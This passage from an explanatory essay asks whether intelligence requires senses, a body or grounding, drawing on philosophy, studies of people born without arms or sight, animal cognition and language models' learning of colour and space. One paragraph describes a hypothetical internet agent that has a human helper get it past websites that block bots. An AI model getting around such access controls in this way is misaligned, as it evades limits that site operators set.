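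This is a good reply to the claim that text is cut off from the world. But the name "Peano" can refer to Peano even when its user knows almost nothing about him, so successful reference is weak evidence of the user's intelligence.

**Reference is only part of meaning.** Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that the octopus story relies on the mistaken assumption that what a word refers to determines its meaning. "Unicorn" refers to nothing, yet people know what it means and can say how a unicorn differs from a horse. Much of that knowledge consists of connections between concepts, which a system might learn from text.

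**Patterns in text may match patterns in the world.** A town map represents the town because the distances on the map match the distances between streets. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) considers whether language models could represent the world through this kind of matching. It points out that the octopus story is most persuasive if causal contact is the only way to connect a representation to the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) supports the matching view with evidence that separately trained text and image models arrange concepts in similar ways. Researchers have also measured what language models learn about colour and space.

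Some of the dispute is about what "understanding" means. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) says that text is obviously enough for learning how concepts relate, but not for learning to act in the physical world. If intelligence means achieving goals, whether text is enough depends on the goal. An octopus that has learned only from text cannot build a catapult, but if it sent good advice about using sticks to someone facing a bear, the advice could save her.

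### Chalmers's pure thinkers

The octopus at least receives messages, but Chalmers argues that a being could think with no senses at all. His "pure thinker" has never been able to sense anything and lacks mental imagery, so it cannot picture a triangle or hear words in its head.

Chalmers's historical model is the floating man, a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully grown, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna thought the man would be certain that he existed, but not that he had limbs or that anything else existed. As Chalmers notes, the man is not quite a pure thinker. He could see if someone uncovered his eyes, and he may be able to feel where his limbs are. The example therefore suggests only that someone can think without using their senses.

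Chalmers then imagines an AI system that has no senses and thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, and proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. One standard proof is to take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so the result must have a prime factor that is not on the list. For example, multiplying 2, 3 and 5 and adding one gives 31, which is a new prime. Nothing in the proof is about colours, sounds or movements. A critic could reply that nobody could acquire the concept of "two" without having seen or felt pairs of things.

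Chalmers then applies a general principle that if something seems conceivable, it is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, which he calls a defeater. The exception matters because people can seem to conceive of impossible things. Someone in 1700 could have thought they were imagining water that contained no hydrogen. But water is H2O, so they would have been imagining some other liquid that looked like water. Someone who imagines a machine thinking without senses could be making a similar mistake.

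### Could thinking have a hidden nature?

Scientists might discover that every clear case of thinking involves some process that requires senses. They might then conclude that thinking *is* that process, as they concluded that water is H2O. A machine without the process would be doing something else, which Chalmers calls "schminking".

Chalmers replies that the concept of thinking is not so closely tied to humans, and that Martians could think in a very different way from us. He adds that even if schminking were not thinking, AI systems that schminked would be on a par with humans who think. The second reply is more useful here because a behavioural definition of intelligence does not depend on what the inner process is called. A system that produced a proof by schminking would still have produced a proof. A hidden nature would matter only if systems without it performed worse, which people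 could test.

Chalmers also looks for a defeater among five existing theories:

- **Concept empiricism** holds that concepts consist partly of sensory experiences or representations. This is plausible for "red". The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz extend it to abstract human concepts, including mathematical ones. Chalmers thinks that the evidence about mathematics favours representations that do not belong to any one sense, and notes that even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have non-sensory concepts.
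- **Externalism** holds that what someone is thinking depends partly on their surroundings. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had the same beliefs about "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids. Thinking about water therefore seems to require some connection to water. It is much harder to imagine a twin planet where "two" means something else.
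- **The extended mind** thesis holds that tools can be part of a person's mind. Chalmers developed it with the philosopher Andy Clark. They argued that an outside process can count as thinking if it works like one inside the head, which assumes that some thinking goes on without tools.
- **The embodied mind** thesis holds that thinking consists partly of bodily processes.
- **The enactive mind** thesis holds that thinking consists partly of movement. Chalmers allows that arithmetic may require mental actions, but sees little reason to think that it requires bodily ones.

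Chalmers gives a similar answer each time. Some thinking probably depends on senses, surroundings or a body, but the arguments do not show that all thinking does. A single pure thinker doing arithmetic would refute that universal claim. Chalmers has no example of one, and he admits that his quick arguments are far from conclusive, but they do put the burden of proof on anyone who says that a pure thinker is impossible.

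Even if Chalmers is right that thought without senses is possible in principle, it may not be physically possible, just as a perpetual motion machine can be imagined but not built. Chalmers also thinks that a human born with no working senses would very likely never develop thought, so people may need senses to become able to think, even if thought itself does not require them.

Chalmers borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Unger that separates these two needs. Suppose that a woman loses all her senses but goes on thinking, and that someone then builds an exact physical duplicate of her. The duplicate has never sensed anything. If thinking depends only on what happens inside the thinker, the duplicate thinks just as well as the original. In that case, a history of sensing is only the usual way to acquire the right inner organisation, and engineers might find another. An externalist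 could deny that the duplicate thinks, because she has never had contact with the world her thoughts are supposed to be about.

### What could a pure thinker think about?

Chalmers thinks a pure thinker could do logic and mathematics and have thoughts about itself, such as "I think, therefore I am". It could also have abstract concepts such as cause, object and law, and wonder whether something outside it was causing its thoughts. If it could observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of how they follow one another.

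But a thinker without senses would know the world only as a structure. It could think of colours as points in a mathematical space without knowing how any of them looked. It could learn the geometry of physical space but would lack whatever people get from seeing things at a distance. It also could not think about Barack Obama in the ordinary way, because nothing would connect it to him. At best, it could form an abstract description that happened to fit him.

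By Legg and Hutter's definition, a pure thinker would have no intelligence, because it cannot act in any environment. Chalmers's "pure thinker/talker", which can receive and produce language but has no other senses, is more relevant to AI. Language gives it many more things to think about, as the table shows.

| Subject of thought | Pure thinker | Pure thinker/talker |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and logic | Yes | Yes |
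| Its own existence | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama | Only through an abstract description | Yes, through his name |
| Red | Only as part of an abstract structure | Also through what people say about it, but not how it looks |
| Riding a bicycle | An abstract theory at most | A fuller theory, but not the skill |
| "That person over there" | No | Only if someone else picks the person out first |

Mandelkern and Linzen describe a human version. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, with no contact with the world except a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He somehow learns to use it well and asks people to get him out. Most people would probably accept that he means it. The example is about what to say if a child in Izzy's position learned a language, although a real child probably never would.

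A thinker without sensory concepts might not be less capable. Chalmers discusses Mary, a character from a well-known thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she gains a new experience. That experience might make some questions about colour easier for an ordinary Mary, but Chalmers suspects that an ideal reasoner could have answered them all without it. In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, his slides for a 2023 debate, he concludes that language models do not need senses to think in general, but arguably need them for some kinds of thinking.

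### Does a human-like mind need human-like eyes?

A mind without a human body might be possible and still be very unlike a human mind. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro argues in *The Mind Incarnate* (2004) that a human-like mind requires a human-like body, and one of his examples is depth vision. A person's eyes are a few centimetres apart, so an object's image falls in a slightly different place in each eye. Vision scientists call this difference disparity, and it gets smaller as the object moves away. In a simplified model with both eyes pointing straight ahead:

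distance = focal length × eye separation / disparity

The focal length is roughly the distance from the lens to the image at the back of the eye, about 17 mm. If the eyes are 65 mm apart, an object 4 m away produces a disparity of 17 × 65 / 4,000, or about 0.28 mm.

Now suppose the same mind gets eyes 13 cm apart. The object's disparity doubles to about 0.55 mm, but the mind still calculates as if its eyes were 6.5 cm apart. It therefore judges the object to be about 2 m away (17 × 65 / 0.55 ≈ 2,000 mm). It would halve every other distance too. Shapiro concludes that the way people see depends on the human body, so a creature with a different body would have a different visual psychology.

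One reply is that the mind could relearn the setting. After a few reaches fell short, it could start doubling its estimates, and this single correction would work at every distance. Children must make a similar adjustment, because their eyes move farther apart as their heads grow. In Marr's terms, the mind would still be using the same procedure with a different number.

Even after relearning the setting, the wide-eyed creature would still see depth more precisely than a person does. If the mind can detect a change in disparity of a thousandth of a millimetre, then for an object 4 m away it could detect a change in distance of about 1.4 cm with ordinary eyes and about 0.7 cm with the wider pair.

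Shapiro's argument works better for bodies that differ more. A creature whose eyes faced in opposite directions, with no overlap between their views, could not use disparity. It might instead judge distance by how quickly things seemed to slide past as it moved. But this is still a difference in how it sees, and the example does not establish whether it would also count, plan or argue differently.

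Clark, in *Pressing the Flesh* (2008), distinguishes two ideas about what the body does for the mind. One is that the body makes a special contribution that nothing else could make. The other is that the body is part of a larger mechanism, along with the brain and the surroundings, so anything that did the same job could replace it. Clark leans towards the second view. Eye separation seems to fit it, since a chip that halved the disparity signal on its way to the brain would let the wide-eyed creature see 4 m as 4 m without relearning. To show that the body makes a special contribution, someone would have to identify a job it does that no other sensor, program or device could do.

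### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that the whole body is replaceable in this sense. By embodiment they mean being present in physical space. By grounding they mean that symbols get consistent meanings from something outside the symbols themselves, which could be a digital environment. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four abilities:

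- **Motivation.** The agent has to prefer some states to others, and Ma and Narayanan say that these values must come from something outside its symbols.
- **Prediction.** This needs no grounding, in their view, because language models predict text from statistical patterns alone.
- **Understanding causes.** The agent has to act and observe what changes, but it can do this in any environment with consistent rules.
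- **Learning from experience.** Programs have taught themselves to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by trial and error, without a physical board.

They conclude that an agent could have all four abilities without a body, but not without grounding. If these abilities are enough for intelligence, then intelligence does not require a body. But this does not show that intelligence requires grounding, because some other combination of abilities might also be enough and might not require it. Legg and Hutter's table of ready-made answers is one possible example.

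Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language model agent that operates on the internet, where it can write files, run programs and build its own tools. Someone asks it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code, compares how much each kind of work earns, and does more of what pays best. A human helper transfers the money and gets the agent past websites that block bots, but acts only on the agent's instructions. The agent has an input-output loop but no physical body of its own, though it uses the helper's for a few jobs.

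One objection is that computers are physical objects, so every program already has a body. Ma and Narayanan reply that a program gives the same result on different hardware. This shows a program does not need any particular computer, but it still needs a computer. A better answer is that the agent does not sense or act in the physical world through its server, so the server is not its body.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Some researchers count a simulated body as embodiment, and in the loosest sense Ziemke describes, the internet agent is embodied because it and its surroundings affect each other. Someone who says that intelligence requires embodiment in this sense may agree with Ma and Narayanan about every actual system. Ma and Narayanan also use "grounding" more broadly than Harnad, who wanted a symbol such as "horse" to be connected to horses through the senses.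 They would accept a connection to the rules of a computer game.

But two disagreements remain even when people agree on definitions. Some theorists trace intelligence to the need to stay alive, which would require a body that has to maintain itself. Ma and Narayanan answer that survival is just one long and difficult goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could replace it, but they give no example of one that has. The other disagreement is about physical skill. They believe an agent could use images and sound to learn how objects fall and collide, but concede that this would be extremely inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way to learn it.

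## What do unusual human bodies and other animals show?

If some kind of thinking depends on a particular part of the body, people who have never had that part should be worse at it. Psychologists have tested predictions like this by studying people born without arms or sight. Other animals provide a different test, because some solve difficult problems with bodies and brains very unlike ours.

### Understanding arm movements without arms

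When one person watches another wave, some of the brain areas that would control the watcher's own wave become active. According to motor simulation theories, this activity is how the watcher understands the action. In these theories, the brain converts the sight of the movement into the commands that would produce it, runs them without moving the arm, and recognises a movement it already knows how to make. The neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues proposed the best-known version after discovering mirror neurons in macaque monkeys. These cells fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees someone else perform it.

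The theory that we understand other people's actions by simulating them in our own motor system predicts that people born without arms will have trouble understanding arm movements. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested five adults born with absent or severely shortened arms. Eight experiments measured how well they could perceive, anticipate, predict, understand and remember arm movements. Despite some variation between individuals, the five did as well as people with ordinary arms.

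In one experiment, an actress mimed 20 familiar actions, such as playing the guitar and cutting with scissors. Participants tried to name each action after seeing about a third of a second of the mime, then guessed again after each of a series of longer versions, up to about two and a half seconds. The people without arms did not need to see more of each mime than the others did, although they should have if recognizing an action required simulating it.

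People tend to see a moving arm slightly ahead of where it really is, except when the position ahead would be awkward for a real arm to reach. The participants without arms made the same error with the same exception, presumably because they had learned how arms bend by watching other people. This result undermines researchers' earlier view that the pattern is evidence that watchers use their own motor systems to simulate the movement.

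Only one of the five participants described as "born without arms" had no trace of either arm. Another had working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders, so she might have been able to simulate some finger movements. A later study added three participants, two of whom had no arms at all, and the group still recognised mimed actions as efficiently as everyone else.

People born without arms might have developed unusually good vision to compensate, in which case everyone else could still rely on motor simulation to recognise actions. Patients who lose motor control as adults have had less opportunity to adapt. Over three years, as a progressive disease destroyed much of his motor system, a man known as J.R. became worse at performing actions but still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor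 simulation* reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognise expressions they have never been able to make, though it also says that their vision may have compensated.

### When simulation helps

The same researchers later found a task on which having arms does seem to help. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born without ordinary arms, including the original five, with 27 people who had them. Participants watched 40 films that showed an actor only as 12 moving dots, most of them at the joints. Half of the films showed arm actions, such as fishing, and the rest showed actions that viewers could identify without seeing the arms, such as walking backwards.

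The seven participants who had legs scored a median of 10 out of 20 for arm actions and 18 out of 20 for the others, compared with 14 and 17 for the control group. The eighth participant, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse than the controls on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when an actor performed them in ordinary video, so the difficulty came from the dots and not from unfamiliar actions.

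This changed the researchers' minds about part of the 2016 study, which had included the same dot films. In that study, three of the five participants did relatively badly on arm actions, but the other two did slightly better on them than on leg actions, after adjusting for the controls' performance. The researchers had concluded that vision alone was enough even with such poor displays. They later calculated that about 30% of people with arms would show an even bigger advantage for arm actions, so those two participants might have done better if they had had arms.

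They now suggest that people normally recognise an action by matching what they see to a stored description, and use simulation when the match fails. Covertly copying a movement may keep it in memory longer, giving the watcher more time to identify it. They compare this to how patients who can no longer recognise letters by sight can identify them by tracing their shapes.

Results are similar when people judge whether a drawing shows a left or a right hand. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that people take longer when it would be hard to move their own hand into the position shown. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had found that people born without arms do as well as others on simple postures, but they also cite a study in which people born with one missing or malformed hand performed unusually on more complicated ones. In both tasks, motor experience seems to help with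 difficult cases but is not necessary for easy ones. Eight people is a small group, and moving dots are an artificial test, so it is still uncertain how often simulation helps in everyday life.

### Using feet as hands

People born without arms often eat, write and use tools with their feet, so neuroscientists can study them to test whether a brain area that guides hand actions is tied to the hand or to the task. In *Evidence for an effector-independent action system from people born without hands*, Liu, Vannuscorps and colleagues (2020) scanned people while they reached for and grasped objects. The study had only four participants born without arms or hands, and a control group, according to Neuroscience News' *Study of Reaching and Grasping With Hand or Foot Reveals Novel Brain*.

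Activity in the primary sensorimotor areas, which are closely connected to particular muscles and patches of skin, depended on which body part was used. These areas responded most to the hand in the control group and to the foot in the people without hands. But some areas that plan and coordinate movement responded according to whether the person was reaching or grasping, whichever limb they used. In one such area, the left dorsal premotor cortex, the response shifted gradually from depending on the body part at the back to depending on the type of action at the front.

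Reaching and grasping are very old abilities, so evolution might have built brain areas specifically for them. In 2025, Florencia Martinez-Addiego, Yuqi Liu and colleagues studied tool use, which is much more recent. Technology Networks' *How People Born Without Hands Reveal Brain Flexibility* reports that areas usually active when people use tools with their hands were also active when people born without hands used tools with their feet. The primary motor cortex was again an exception, and did not reorganise for foot-based tool use even after a lifetime of practice.

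Some of what the brain does to control a hand is therefore general enough to work with a foot. This fits Andy Clark's idea that anything that does a body part's job can replace it. But a scan shows only that an area is active during a task, not that the task depends on it. All the participants also had some limb to act with, so the results don't show how a brain would develop without one.

### What people born blind know about appearance

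David Hume thought that people born blind had no idea of colours, and John Locke imagined a blind person who could say that marigolds are yellow but thought "yellow" was a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested this kind of knowledge. They gave animal names, in Braille or print, to 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, and another 35 sighted people took part online.

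In one task, blind and sighted participants sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, such as a swan and a sheep, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put both in the same pile. They then measured how closely the two groups' shares matched, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

They also measured how easily sighted people could describe their piles, using the chance that two descriptions picked at random contain the same word. If four of five people call a pile "white" and the fifth calls it "pale", 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the score is 0.6.

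| | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | How consistently sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Of the three features, blind people did worst on colour. Sighted people grouped polar bears with sheep and swans because all are white, but blind people's piles had no such pattern. Colour is the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions.

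Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds can work out that they have feathers and wings. Colour is harder to infer because animals of the same kind come in many colours. Several errors fit this explanation. Between 30% and 50% of blind participants said that elephants, rhinos and hippos have fur, which most land mammals have. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, but most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird.

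Inference sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight. Sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily. Just over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three quarters of the sighted ones said that they have skin.

The poor results on colour have other possible explanations. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors* (2019), Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis argue that the way sighted people talk does little to teach these colours. If so, the poor results may come from what blind people hear, not how they learn. Locke's explanation was that blind people can connect the word "round" to a memory of touch but have never experienced anything white. Kim and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out. If Locke was right, even knowledge of shape gained through language relies partly on touch.

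Knowledge about colour includes more than knowing which animals are white. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people why things have the colours they do. Barratt (2021) reports in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for bananas, while nearly all the sighted participants did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to share a colour, and thought two books were less likely to.

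Blind and sighted participants drew the same distinctions about things nobody had ever seen. The researchers described an imaginary island whose people had green gems used for power and yellow devices for spraying chemicals in the home. Participants judged how likely it was that the next object of each kind would be the same colour. Both groups expected a match for natural objects and for artificial objects whose colour served a purpose, but were less sure about other artificial objects. Nobody could have memorised the answers, so blind people must have a general understanding of what colour depends on. The two groups also explained the colours of real objects similarly. About half of each group said that objects such as stop signs have their colours by convention, and a quarter said that the colour makes them easier to see.

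Blind and sighted people may still store knowledge of object colours differently. Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, found that some brain regions support this knowledge only in sighted people, while a region near the front of the left temporal lobe supports it in both groups. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, place one of the sighted-only regions in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. A sighted person seems to store the colour of a rose in two forms, one of which depends on having seen colours. A blind person can have the other and use it to reason about roses. None of these studies tests whether blind people know what red looks like, which is the knowledge Chalmers thinks a being without vision would lack.

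### Helen Keller and the limits of these cases

The American writer Helen Keller was born able to see and hear, and lost both abilities through an illness at 19 months. By then she had already learned a few words, including a version of "water", as she recalled in *The Story of My Life* (1903). She kept touch, smell and taste, so her case does not prove that a mind can develop without senses, although people sometimes cite it as proof. At the age of six she understood that things have names, when her teacher Anne Sullivan spelled "water" into one of her hands while water from a pump ran over the other. This is very close to what Stevan Harnad meant by grounding, because she connected a symbol to a thing through a sense.

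Keller's life shows that a person can write books and earn a university degree with much less sensory information than most people have. It cannot show what would happen with none. Neither can the experiments, because the people in them all had several working senses and living bodies that they could move.

The people in these studies also had human brains. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of those brains for hundreds of millions of years in animals that saw, moved and looked for food. Someone born without arms may inherit brain areas already suited to planning a reach, and someone born blind may inherit a readiness to sort animals into kinds. The studies therefore test whether a person needs a certain body part during their lifetime, but they can't test whether such a brain could have come about without bodies.

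### Octopuses

By studying other animals, researchers can compare lineages as well as individuals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Large brains evolved separately on the two branches. The table gives rough dates for three animals whose problem-solving biologists have studied closely.

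| | When its ancestors split from ours | What it handles objects with | Layered neocortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephant | About 100 million years ago | Trunk | Yes |
| Raven | About 320 million years ago | Beak and feet | No |
| Octopus | More than 500 million years ago | Eight arms with suckers | No |

A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two thirds of them in its arms. Its suckers can taste as well as feel. In *Control of Octopus Arm Extension by a Peripheral Motor Program* (2001), German Sumbre and colleagues cut the connection between an arm and the brain and then stimulated the arm. It still extended almost normally, with a bend travelling from base to tip. The arm's own nervous system can evidently produce the movement without the brain specifying every detail.

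An octopus's brain can still direct an arm. In *Octopus vulgaris Uses Visual Information to Determine the Location of Its Arm* (2011), Tamar Gutnick and colleagues trained octopuses to put a single arm through a transparent maze with three compartments. The arm had to leave the water on the way, so it could not find the food by taste. Most of the octopuses learned to guide it to the right compartment by sight.

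Octopuses can also learn by watching others, according to Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto's *Observational Learning in Octopus vulgaris* (1992). They trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one and let untrained octopuses watch. The watchers then usually attacked the same ball, without being rewarded for it. This may not be imitation, since seeing another octopus attack a ball could have drawn their attention to it. But the ability is surprising in an animal that mostly lives alone. Julian Finn and colleagues filmed wild octopuses carrying coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later hiding inside them. Because the shells are awkward to carry and give little protection on the way, Finn and colleagues classed them as tools in *Defensive tool use in a coconut-carrying octopus* (2009).

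An octopus arm can bend anywhere, but when an octopus brings food to its mouth, it stiffens the arm into segments with temporary joints, rather like a shoulder, elbow and wrist. In *Octopuses Use a Human-like Strategy to Control Precise Point-to-Point Arm Movements* (2006), Sumbre and colleagues worked out how the octopus places the middle joint. One wave of muscle activity starts at the base of the arm, another starts where the arm is holding the food, and the joint forms where they meet. Animals with very different bodies can therefore solve the same problem in similar ways, at least in controlling a limb.

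Octopuses are also a difficult case for Anaxagoras, who thought hands made humans the most intelligent animals. Their arms are excellent at gripping and exploring, but octopuses have no technology beyond things like borrowed shells, so good manipulators are evidently not enough by themselves. Their short lives may partly explain this lack of technology, since most octopuses live only a year or two and never meet their parents.

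### Crows and ravens

Mammals do much of their complex thinking with the neocortex, a sheet of neurons arranged in six layers. Birds have no such sheet, and many anatomists once assumed that they could not be very intelligent. The corresponding part of a bird's brain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of small, tightly packed neurons. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium. A capuchin monkey has roughly as many in its cortex, although its whole brain weighs more than three times as much as the raven's.

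The layouts of bird and mammal brains may be more alike than they look. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (2020), Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in parts of the pigeon and barn owl pallium cross at right angles, much as they do in the mammalian cortex. Crows and ravens clearly don't need a six-layered cortex for what they can do, but they might need some finer pattern of connections.

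The most disputed ability is planning. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested five ravens. The birds first learned to open a box of food with a particular stone. Later the experimenters showed them the box without the stone, then took the box away. After a delay, the birds could choose one object from a tray that held the stone and several useless objects, and the experimenters brought the box back 15 minutes later. The ravens picked the stone in about four out of five trials and usually used it. They did at least as well when they had to wait until the next day. They also learned to save a token that they could later exchange with a person for food. Wild ravens do not normally use tools or barter, so they are unlikely to have an instinct for either.

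Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf gave a simpler explanation in *Flexible Planning in Ravens?* (2017). During training, only the stone and the token had led to food, so the ravens might have picked whatever they associated with food, without thinking about the future. Johan Lind supported this in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), with a computer model that learns only from associations and rewards. In his simulations, the value of the food gradually spread back to the objects and actions that led to it, until the model chose the tool over the alternatives about as often as ravens did.

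A better test offers several tools that have all led to food, so that the right choice depends on which task is coming. Markus Boeckle and colleagues ran such a test with New Caledonian crows, which make tools in the wild (*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, 2020). The crows saw one of the boxes they had learned to open. Five minutes later they chose from five objects, and ten minutes after that they got access to the box. They tended to choose the tool that fitted the box they had seen, rather than tools that had been useful with other boxes or a small piece of food. A general liking for rewarded objects cannot explain this, although a crow might still have learned to associate each box with its own tool.

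Both sides agree on what the ravens did but disagree about the procedure behind it, which belongs to David Marr's algorithmic level. By a behavioural definition of intelligence, a raven that reliably keeps the tool it will need tomorrow is acting intelligently, even if it never imagines tomorrow. Its choices from a tray can only partly settle whether it does this the way a person would.

### Tests built for hands

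An animal can also fail a test because the test does not suit its body. For years, elephants had a poor record at using sticks to reach food, although they are intelligent in other ways and a trunk can hold a stick easily. *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), by Preston Foerder and colleagues, attributes this to the test. The researchers hung food out of reach of three zoo elephants and left sticks and other objects nearby. None used a stick, but a seven-year-old male called Kandula eventually pushed a large plastic cube under the food, stood on it with his front feet and reached up with his trunk.

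He had not found this solution by trial and error during the tests. When the experimenters moved the cube, he fetched it, and when they took it away, he used other objects. Given smaller objects, he tried stacking them. Foerder and colleagues suggest that sticks were the wrong tool because an elephant finds food by smelling and feeling with its trunk. Holding a stick interferes with that search, as a tool that covered a person's eyes would interfere with picking fruit. Christiaan Huygens had likewise judged the trunk only by tasks that suit hands.

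Only one of the three elephants solved the problem, so the study does not show that elephants can generally do this. But one success is enough to show that the earlier failures were not good evidence that elephants can't.

Gibbons had done badly at pulling in food on a string, which other primates manage easily. Their long, hooked fingers suit swinging from branches but make it hard to pick up a string lying flat on the floor. When Benjamin Beck raised the strings in *A Study of Problem Solving by Gibbons* (1967), the gibbons pulled in the food. Raising the strings made them easier to grip but did not change the reasoning the task required. Psychologists now worry that tests of AI systems may have a similar anthropocentric bias.

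Better tests can still reveal real limits on what an animal can do. But a failure is informative only if the animal could see what mattered, could make the necessary movement and wanted the reward. Success doesn't raise these doubts, though researchers still have to rule out simpler ways of passing.

### Every animal has a body

These animals are strong evidence that flexible problem-solving doesn't require a human shape. Elephants, ravens and octopuses all lack hands. Ravens and octopuses also lack a six-layered cortex, and octopuses have no skeleton. However, these animals' abilities are narrower than a person's, and no octopus or raven succeeds in nearly as wide a range of environments. Someone could therefore still argue that human-level intelligence needs something like hands, perhaps because it depends on technology and writing. People born without hands weaken that argument, since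 they can learn to write and use technology with their feet, and they live among others who already have technology and writing.

Animals cannot show whether intelligence requires a living body, because every animal has one and must keep itself alive. Elephants, ravens and octopuses also have neurons, as people do, and even octopuses inherited theirs from an ancestor they share with us. The animal kingdom would look the same whether intelligence depended on a living body or evolution just had no other way to produce it, since evolution works only on things that live and reproduce.

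## What can be learned about the sensed world from text alone?

A text-only language model has never seen, touched or moved anything, so it can help show what a system can learn without a body. Such models contain a lot of information about colour and space, and less about movement. But people with bodies wrote the models' training text, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### How text can mirror what people perceive

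Words for similar things tend to appear near the same other words. People write about red and orange fires and blue skies, so a program that only counts words can group "red" with "orange" rather than with "blue". Writers also tend to mention nearby places together, so a story about Boston is more likely to mention Providence than San Diego. *Language, Environment, and Robotic Navigation* (2024) describes research with Latent Semantic Analysis, an early method that represents words by the other words that appear near them. The method's representations of American cities reproduced a map of the United States, even though the text left out much of the map.

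Suppose that a program counts how often three colour words appear near "fire" and "sky" in every thousand uses. These numbers are invented:

| | Near "fire" | Near "sky" |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9 | 1 |
| Orange | 6 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 7 |

Nobody can compare these counts directly with what people see, because the two have no common unit. Neuroscientists developed a way around this called representational similarity analysis, which compares distances instead:

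1. Ask people how different each pair of colours looks, for example on a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Calculate how far apart the same words are in the program. If each row of counts is a point on a graph, red and blue are 8 apart in one direction and 6 in the other, so the distance is √(64 + 36) = 10.
3. Check whether the two sets of distances come in the same order.

| Pair | Difference according to people | Distance in the program |
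|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2 | 3.0 |
| Red and blue | 7 | 10.0 |
| Orange and blue | 9 | 7.8 |

Red and orange are the closest pair in both columns. The columns differ only in whether blue is farther from red or from orange. One common score, Kendall's tau, compares the distances two at a time, subtracts the number of comparisons where the columns differ in order from the number where they match, and divides by the total number of comparisons. The result here is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. A score of 1 means the order is the same, 0 means there is no relation, and −1 means the order is reversed. Another common score, Spearman's correlation, gives 0.5 for the same table, so results from studies that use different scores are not directly comparable.

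A language model represents a word with hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two, but the steps are the same. The method is limited because it compares only relations. Someone who saw every colour as its opposite would produce much the same distances between colours as everyone else. A high score can therefore show only that a model has captured the kind of abstract structure that Chalmers thinks a being without senses could grasp, not that it has anything like the experience of red.

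### Colours, directions and maps

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues applied this method to colour. They took the 153 distances between the 18 most common colour names in a standard colour space, where colours that look more different are farther apart. They then put each name into hundreds of simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the numbers that three early language models produced for it.

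BERT, the best-known of the three models, reached a tau of 0.24 with these sentences. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlation was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the match was not an accident. But the match was loose, and simpler methods came close. Counts of neighbouring words reached 0.17, and an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers reached 0.23. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Abdou and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that people communicate about warm colours more efficiently, so models may learn most about the parts of experience that people describe best.

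Matching distances do not show that a model can connect its words to anything. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether GPT-3, which had learned only from text, could do this. They typed out small worlds as grids of 0s containing a single 1 and labelled each grid with the direction of the 1. After giving GPT-3 examples of some directions, such as north and east, they asked it to name others, such as south and west. In the colour version, they gave it the numerical codes computers use for the main colours and shades of red, then asked it to name shades of blue.

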